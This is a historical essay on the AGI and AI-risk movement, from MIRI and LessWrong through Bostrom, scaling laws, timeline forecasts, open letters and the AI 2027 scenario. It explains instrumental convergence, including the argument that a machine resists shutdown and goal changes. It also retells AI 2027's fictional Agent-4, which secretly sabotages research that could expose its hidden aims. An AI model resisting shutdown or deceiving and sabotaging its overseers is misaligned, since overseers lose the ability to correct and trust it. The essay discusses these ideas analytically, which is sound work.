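The Singularity Institute had to find a new name after selling the Singularity Summit in December 2012, and it did market research before choosing "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI). MIRI (2013) reported that researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name does not indicate what the staff expect to happen. MIRI regarded that as an advantage and compared the name with those of university departments. It kept its mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

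MIRI also changed its work, describing the shift on its new website as one from "movement-building" to technical research. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, had written that its community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to pay them. The institute had passed its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

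The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same choice of words in 2014, using "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" because, he wrote, "singularity" had picked up too many meanings and utopian associations to be useful. A company can try to build "AGI", and a student can write a thesis in "AI safety". Neither term commits the speaker to a date or to Kurzweil's predictions about brain-scanning robots. Gieryn described scientists using boundary-work to keep outsiders out, but here outsiders used it to get in while hardly changing their argument.

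The word "singularity" came back once the people using it had enough standing. In June 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis predicted that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined the word as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. This definition is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to Vinge's unpredictable future.

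### LessWrong and effective altruism

Many of the people who took up these questions met through LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky created in 2009. They called themselves rationalists, and their core reading was the "Sequences", his long series of blog posts about probability, common errors of reasoning and artificial intelligence. He also wrote a Harry Potter novel in which Harry investigates magic scientifically, and a quarter of the LessWrong users in a 2013 survey had found the site through it. Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, started that year. Members met at local gatherings and at the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops, and in the San Francisco Bay Area many shared houses.

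Effective altruism began separately, around philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill at Oxford, and took its name in 2011. Its members ask how money or a career can do the most good, and many gave to global health charities. AI became a priority for them partly because of a calculation about extinction risk. With eight billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. This calculation can appeal even to a donor who thinks near-term AGI is unlikely, but it is hard to tell whether a project has lowered the risk by one in a million or had no effect.

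The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Biological Anchors*, a review on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put the foundation's resources at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in AI safety. By July 2022 the foundation had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin also supported rationalist organisations or people. With so few donors, the field could grow quickly without its researchers having to persuade government grant committees.

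Rationalists also made a habit of forecasting, trying to state their beliefs as probabilities and check them later. A person is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Rationalists practised on elections and technology, bet against each other, and used forecasting platforms. AGI timelines became an ordinary subject of conversation, and in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year scenario running to 2026.

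This kind of practice helps less with AGI. An election forecaster learns the result within months and can adjust, but someone who predicts AGI in 2050 may wait decades for any correction. Forecasters also influence each other. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although nearly everyone outside her circle would have said they were too short. She added that she was less curious about the outsiders' view than she thought she should be.

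### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico letter

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. His *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) argued that superintelligent AI could be dangerous, and readers could take the argument seriously without having heard of the Extropians.

The argument that a superintelligence could be dangerous without malice rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine could be brilliant at engineering and have no goal except making more paper clips. The young Yudkowsky had assumed the opposite when he expected a superintelligence to be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. A machine with the goal of making paper clips and one with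 the goal of proving theorems would both do better if they stayed switched on, acquired resources and stopped people from changing their goals. But the argument also assumes that the machine pursues its goal single-mindedly, and critics doubted that engineers would build such a machine.

Bostrom also restated Good's feedback loop as an equation in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the system does most of the work itself, the effort is proportional to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant, but if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth is steady. The equation doesn't establish which case is real, but sceptics can use it to identify which assumptions to dispute.

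In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom didn't predict that AGI would arrive soon, and his argument didn't depend on it. Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation whose founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people from the older movement. Hassabis, Musk, Bostrom and Vinge attended, but journalists were not allowed in. An open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical 2008 panel, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Musk gave $10 million for research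 grants.

The letter doesn't mention superintelligence, but an accompanying list of research topics discusses an intelligence explosion as one possibility to study, alongside more immediate problems such as the reliability of self-driving cars. A researcher could therefore sign without expecting AGI within their lifetime, and LeCun publicly dismissed the singularity at the time. The meeting made it respectable to work on AI safety, but it is weak evidence that those who signed the letter expected AGI soon.

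### Mars, coffee and moonshine

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody yet knew enough about such machines to do useful work on the problem, even if it might someday arise, and that worrying about it distracted people from nearer problems, such as job losses.

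LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, repeated the objection that exponential trends level off, and pointed out that a curve that will level off looks exponential at first. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, evolution gave humans both because our ancestors had to compete to survive, but engineers have no reason to build that drive into AI.

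The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI any time in the next few hundred years. He thought that when people saw a machine do one thing well, they assumed it had the general competence of a person who could do the same thing. For example, someone who can caption a photograph of people playing frisbee can usually also say how big a frisbee is and whether people can eat it, but the captioning programs of the time could not.

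Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered all three. He told Ng that companies were already spending billions to build human-level AI, and that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe on arrival. He answered those who were sure that AGI was centuries off with the case of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

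Rutherford's mistake shows that an expert's confident "never" can fail quickly, but Russell could have found many more cases where the experts were right. His reply to LeCun has more substance. A robot told only to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a built-in drive to survive, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun thought engineers would add safeguards to the robot's objectives and correct mistakes as they appeared, as they do with other machines. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the early mistakes would be small enough to correct, and neither had a machine capable enough to test this.

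### Two laboratories with AGI as their aim

Meanwhile, investors were funding companies to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis said the plan was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else" (quoted in the London Review of Books, 2016).

DeepMind had several links to the older community. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that the company's name first appeared in public on Hassabis's opening slide at the 2010 Singularity Summit. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who was paying for the conference. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) recounts that at a party in Thiel's house he talked about chess, and why the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel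 became DeepMind's first major investor. Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky had inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped to connect the company with Thiel. Tallinn's fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Thiel liked investing in DeepMind partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he thought the company was too expensive and too mainstream. A LessWrong *Book review* of a history of DeepMind finds it bizarre that he thought the company too mainstream that year, when most AI researchers still avoided the word "AGI". Because it was short of money, DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014.

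Fear of superhuman AI motivated OpenAI's founding as much as hope for it did. In two blog posts in early 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and praised Bostrom's book. He thanked Muehlhauser, still MIRI's director, for reading drafts. That December, Altman, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit, with Thiel among those pledging money. Musk in particular didn't want Google to control the technology alone. This repeated Vinge's argument about competition, that if someone is going to build the technology, careful people should build it first. The same argument can justify any number of new laboratories, and in 2021 a group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, with Tallinn leading its first large investment round.

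OpenAI's 2018 charter made safe and beneficial AGI its formal mission. Two well-funded laboratories now had a goal that few university departments would have proposed in a grant application. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the company, which Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* cites as an example of the mysticism around the term.

### The scaling hypothesis and GPT-3

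Until about 2019, people who expected AGI had no agreed account of how to build it. The scaling hypothesis became that account. It holds that a fairly simple learning system becomes more generally capable with more computing power and data, so engineers don't need a new theory of intelligence for each ability.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with more computing power. They trained models of many sizes to predict the next word of a text. The prediction error fell smoothly, in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the computing power used in training. Ten times more computing power lowers the error by about 11%, and a thousand times more lowers it by about 29%. The gains are small for the money, but the trend held over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could estimate a larger model's prediction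 error before paying to train it. The curve doesn't show how low that error must be before a model can run a laboratory.

OpenAI tested the idea at scale with GPT-3, which it announced that May. The model had much the same design as the previous year's GPT-2 but 175 billion adjustable parameters, over a hundred times as many. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. It added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so memorization of those exact sums doesn't explain the result. However, GPT-3 got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right.

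GPT-3 impressed people who compared it with earlier models, because it could do arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it and the curve showed no sign of flattening. Others looked at what it still got wrong and were not impressed. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death. They concluded that it had learned how words go together but not how the world works, and they expected more data to improve the imitation without closing that gap. Both sides described GPT-3 accurately, but they disagreed about whether such errors would shrink with scale, which could not be settled from GPT-3 alone. DeepMind shared OpenAI's goal, but it too had underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while, according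 to the same book review.

### From computing trends to a date

If computing power is what matters, a forecaster can estimate how much AGI needs and when someone will be able to afford it. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) is the most thorough attempt at this, and its approach is usually known as "biological anchors". Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to help it decide what to fund. If there was a good case for at least a 10% chance of AGI within about 20 years, the foundation could fund work on the companies and methods of the day. If AGI was 40 to 80 years off, it made more sense to teach people whose children might become AI researchers.

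Cotra explained the method in an interview with Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Her report tried to estimate, in five steps, how much computation it would take to find the right program, which Kurzweil's hardware forecasts had left out.

1. **Choose a target.** She forecast "transformative" AI, which would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.
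2. **Estimate the brain's computing power.** Her colleague Joe Carlsmith's central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's.
3. **Adjust for engineering.** Human designs are often less efficient than nature's, but the AI need not match a person in everything. On balance she assumed a model ten times larger than the brain.
4. **Estimate the cost of training it.** This depends heavily on the "horizon", which is how long a system must act before it finds out whether it did well. A model predicting words finds out at once. If each lesson took a year instead of a second, the same number of lessons would need about thirty million times as much computing.
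5. **Work out when someone could pay.** She projected falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets.

Since nobody knew the right answer to the fourth step, she used six, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets them out:

| Anchor | What training must match | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
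| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our ancestry | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

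The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even these were too low. GPT-3 had used about 10²³ operations.

For the last step, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. At these rates, the size of an affordable training run grows tenfold roughly every two and a half years. If a laboratory could afford the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations in 2025, the medium-horizon anchor would be about seven and a half tenfold steps away. It would be reached 19 years later, in 2044, or somewhat later if spending hit its ceiling first. Averaging over all the anchors, Cotra got about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

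Estimates of the computation needed for training spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, so the result depended heavily on judgment. Cotra said that most of her critics objected to how she weighted the possibilities. But she thought extrapolating from AI's past achievements was worse, because people can't agree on what to measure. For example, one person might say AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and has a thousand years to go, while another says it has mastered vision and language and is nearly finished.

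Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He didn't think the brain's computing budget was much of a guide to what a quite different design would need, and he expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that progress had mostly come from scaling, as Cotra assumed, and that her largest error was in the input she had studied least, the rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithms had improved about threefold a year instead of by about 30%. With corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030. A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, defended Yudkowsky, arguing that the hard part was estimating how much computing AGI needs and that Cotra had got this badly wrong. The corrected date doesn't answer this objection, because it still depends on the anchors.

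By 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she had changed the target. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up everything else. This change restored Good's feedback loop, which the 2020 forecast had left out by assuming that progress in algorithms and chips would continue at a fixed rate.

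## 2023 to 2025: Open letters, dated scenarios and online camps

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Until then, most people could judge claims about AI only from examples that researchers chose to publish. Developers could pay to use GPT-3, but it had learned only to continue a text, and getting useful answers took some skill. OpenAI addressed this by training the model further to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites a finding that raters liked a small model trained this way about as much as a model more than a hundred times its size without this training. Some of the abilities that astonished the public therefore already existed in earlier models, but few people had managed to use them.

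A teacher could now give a chatbot an essay question, and a lawyer could ask it about a case, and each could judge the answer better than an AI researcher could. But these conversations showed only what the chatbot could do at the time. To decide whether AGI was five years away or fifty, people also needed to know how fast the systems were improving and whether that would continue, and for this they still depended on specialists who disagreed. Some specialists were changing their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, said he had once thought smarter-than-human AI was at least 30 to 50 years away but no longer thought so.

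### Three public statements

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting, dated its next major letter eight days after the release of GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

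Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign, according to Fortune (2023). Yoshua Bengio signed too, and the total eventually reached 31,810.

Critics attacked the letter for opposite reasons. Its first citation was a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who promptly published a rebuttal. They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Andrew Ng thought that a moratorium would hold back useful work and that governments could not sensibly enforce one. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, backed if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke it. No leading laboratory announced a pause,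 and Musk had already registered a new AI company, xAI.

That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", with pandemics and nuclear war named as other risks on that scale. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of the three best-known AGI laboratories, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, but notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the centre confirmed each signature by email or in person, a sensible precaution given that pranksters had added false names to the pause letter.

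The sentence contains no date, probability or policy. Someone who put the risk at 1% over two centuries could sign it without contradiction, so it is poor evidence that the signatories expected AGI soon. It does show that the chief executives of three companies were willing to say publicly that the technology they were building might kill everyone, a claim that only a few years earlier could have made a researcher sound like a crank.

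Governments responded with summits and reporting rules. The day after the statement came out, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at it very carefully. In November 2023 he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had once talked about thinking machines. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm. President Biden had just ordered American developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, put extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. None of these measures imposed a pause. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the following month Vice President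 JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asked for more than the institute had in 2023. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The institute reported over 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 about a week later. The institute later gave two different counts, 71,390 on the statement's website and 134,015 in its list of open letters.

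The signatories had varied backgrounds. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed again, but the three chief executives who had signed in 2023 did not.

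These people did not all hold the same view of the future. The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that superintelligence was unnecessary, an objection that applies whether it is five years away or a hundred. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a mild reading of the word "prohibition", and the statement doesn't say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% did not want a race to build it. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development from the total, which counts everyone without an opinion as an opponent.

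Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the 2023 letter. No government adopted the new statement's proposed prohibition in 2025, and in December Trump signed an order meant to discourage American states from regulating AI.

### "Situational Awareness"

The statements avoided dates, but two long texts from the same years gave them. The first was the 165-page *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Aschenbrenner had graduated top of his class at Columbia at nineteen and joined the OpenAI team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his account that he was fired for showing a safety document to outside experts, which the company regarded as a leak. In June he published *Situational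 Awareness* and launched a fund to invest in AGI.

Aschenbrenner defined AGI as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he called its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued this by counting factors of ten in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the savings from better algorithms. If a laboratory uses ten times the computing power, and its algorithms need a tenth as much for the same result, its effective compute increases a hundredfold.

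Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-2 could barely count to five, and GPT-4 beat most high-school students in their own exams, so he compared the gain to going from a preschooler to a clever teenager. Computing power and algorithms had each been increasing effective compute about tenfold every two years. If both trends continued for four more years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10² × 10² = 10⁴. His best guess was 10⁵, which would require something beyond the trend, such as a $100 billion computing cluster, which he thought plausible but less certain than a smaller one. That would be an improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027, and he expected it to take models from the level of a good school-leaver to that of an expert.

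He also thought the models of 2024 were held back by limits that engineers could fix fairly easily, and he called fixing them "unhobbling". The models answered without first working through the problem, kept no memory between conversations and could barely use a computer. They could reason coherently for a few hundred words, about what a person thinks in a few minutes. A model that could keep going for millions of words could work on a problem for the equivalent of months. In the board game Hex, researchers had found that about sixteen times more computing during play made up for ten times less during training, so longer thinking might improve results as much as a much larger model would.

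The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak point. Engineers can measure computing power, but nobody has a scale that converts it into years of schooling, and GPT-4 matched a clever teenager only in exams. On a test made from real software problems, it solved about 2%, or between 14% and 23% when a program called Devin helped it plan and use tools. Aschenbrenner took such gaps as a sign that large, easy gains remained, but they could equally have meant that exam results exaggerated what the model could do.

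*From AGI to Superintelligence* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) opens with Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine and uses Good's feedback loop to get from AGI to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner calculated that the chips available by 2027 could run perhaps 100 million automated researchers. He estimated that they would speed up progress tenfold rather than a millionfold, because researchers also need chips for their experiments, and the supply of those would not increase. Algorithms that had improved by half an order of magnitude a year would then improve by five orders of magnitude in a year, enough for a third improvement of the same size on top of AGI.

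Aschenbrenner credited the best objection to a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contributed so little to progress at the leading laboratories. If they achieve little because they lack computing power, adding more researchers who also lack it might not help much. Aschenbrenner replied that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. Colleagues had told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative tests could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. This is a reasonable guess by people who do the work, but nobody had tested it, and the whole timetable after AGI depends on it. Aschenbrenner also acknowledged a "very real chance" that progress would stall before AGI, because companies were running out of text to train on.

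In the rest of the essay, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, that American laboratories were practically handing their secrets to China, and that the US government would be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This is Vinge's argument about competition, now addressed to national security officials.

Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that he relied on a lot of speculation, but recommended the essay as a guide to what powerful people in Silicon Valley were telling each other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a friend and former colleague of Aschenbrenner's, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" in a blog post. That September,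 Ivanka Trump recommended it online and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Aschenbrenner about it at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI its leading recommendation. It is hard to tell whether its members took the idea from Aschenbrenner or from the conversations he was reporting. By the following year, investors had entrusted his fund with more than $1.5 billion, so they evidently took his forecast seriously, and he now had a financial reason to want others to do the same.

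### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) tells a story month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had correctly anticipated several developments in a 2021 scenario, then worked at OpenAI and left. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They based the plot on trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from over a hundred people.

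"AI 2027" follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that trains its models above all to help with AI research. For each stage, the scenario gives a progress multiplier, which is how much faster the company's algorithms improve than they would without AI help. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week's work yields as much progress as a week and a half of unaided work.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
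|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well under close supervision, but fails at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outdoes the best human programmers, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in large teams | Does most of the research, with people choosing some directions | 10 |
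| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outdoes any human at AI research | 50 |

Superintelligence follows in December.

In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithms improve at only four times the normal rate. As in Amdahl's law, the slower steps limit the overall speed. Even when programming is nearly instantaneous, the company still has to wait for experiments and decide which ones are worth running. By June, algorithms improve at 10 times the normal rate, but they supply only about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power and continues at its old speed, so the overall rate is about (10 + 1)/2, or five and a half times normal.

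The rest of the AI 2027 scenario depends on a superhuman programmer arriving in March 2027. AI 2027 reaches that date by extending a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which had been doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, the tasks would lengthen only about sixtyfold in two years, from minutes to hours. The scenario needs AI that can reliably finish work that takes a person years, so each doubling has to take less time than the last. AI 2027 states this assumption and acknowledges that its forecasts are much less certain after 2026.

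In the story, China steals Agent-2, which makes both governments reluctant to slow down. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, so it develops aims of its own and quietly sabotages research that might expose them. The company's safety team finds suggestive evidence but no proof, and someone leaks its memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives must then decide whether to stop using the system. The story has one ending for each decision, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The team recommended neither. In 2026 it published a scenario it would prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

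The year in the title *AI 2027* was the one its authors thought most likely, but the notes give their median dates as 2028 to 2035. Many readers were therefore only partly right to take the title as the authors' forecast. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and the next four years 12%, 10%, 8% and 6%. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until 2031. The authors first put the distinction between the most likely year and the median in a footnote, then moved it to the introduction in November 2025.

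Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), a blog post from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo had founded. He appeared on the *New York Times*' technology podcast and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and team members spoke at Harvard and at OpenAI. Bengio recommended the scenario while remarking that nobody has a crystal ball. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had studied the scenario's models before publication, expected superhuman programmers to take longer than in the scenario because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. Its forecasters found the story far-fetched at the time, but a year later they thought many of its details were uncomfortably close to events.

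The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 under the headline *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Six days later he published an interview with JD Vance, in which the vice president said he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter is popular with rationalists, was delighted in *AI #117* that Vance was thinking about the question. *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, a column in Matthew Yglesias's political newsletter Slow Boring, criticised Vance's remarks and urged voters to look for leaders who were thoughtful about AI. Both reactions are fair, because Vance treated loss of control as a real possibility but gave the same reason for not stopping as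 the officials in the scenario.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known alternative appeared the same month. In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly, over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor separated the invention of a method from the making of useful products, and from the time people and organisations take to change how they work. Progress on benchmarks is mainly progress in inventing methods. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings, trained their workers and changed how they managed them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 as evidence that AI was following the same path. In the survey, 40% of American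 adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. Such failures make hospitals cautious, and regulators make them more so. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that superintelligence would bring the power that others feared. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and other people's resistance limit success at those tasks more than a lack of intelligence does.

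The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, answered that year in a post titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The post argued that people were already adopting chatbots unusually quickly, including doctors and others in supposedly cautious professions, who opened a website without waiting for their employers. The more important reply was already in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself and uses them for AI research, so the intelligence explosion is well under way before any hospital or factory has to change. Aschenbrenner had made the same point when he wrote that AI needed to automate only AI research.

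If that is right, slow adoption elsewhere delays the benefits of AI without delaying superintelligence. But AI systems may need practice in the outside world to become good at working in it. Self-driving cars improved partly through years of cautious driving on real roads, and a simulated company might be a poor substitute for a real one. Evidence about how fast businesses adopt chatbots can't settle this, and it would help more to know how well AI trained inside a laboratory copes outside it.

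Late in 2025 the two sides wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed about how likely any of this was in the next few years.

### After GPT-5

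OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. For more than two years, people had used the name as shorthand for the next major advance in AI, and Altman had posted a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars* the evening before the launch. Many users found the model only somewhat better than what they already had, and some demanded the return of its friendlier predecessor. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) was drafted before the launch and needed no changes afterwards, which it took as a sign of how uneventful the launch was. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the "doomer narratives" of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. Altman agreed that month that investors were overexcited.

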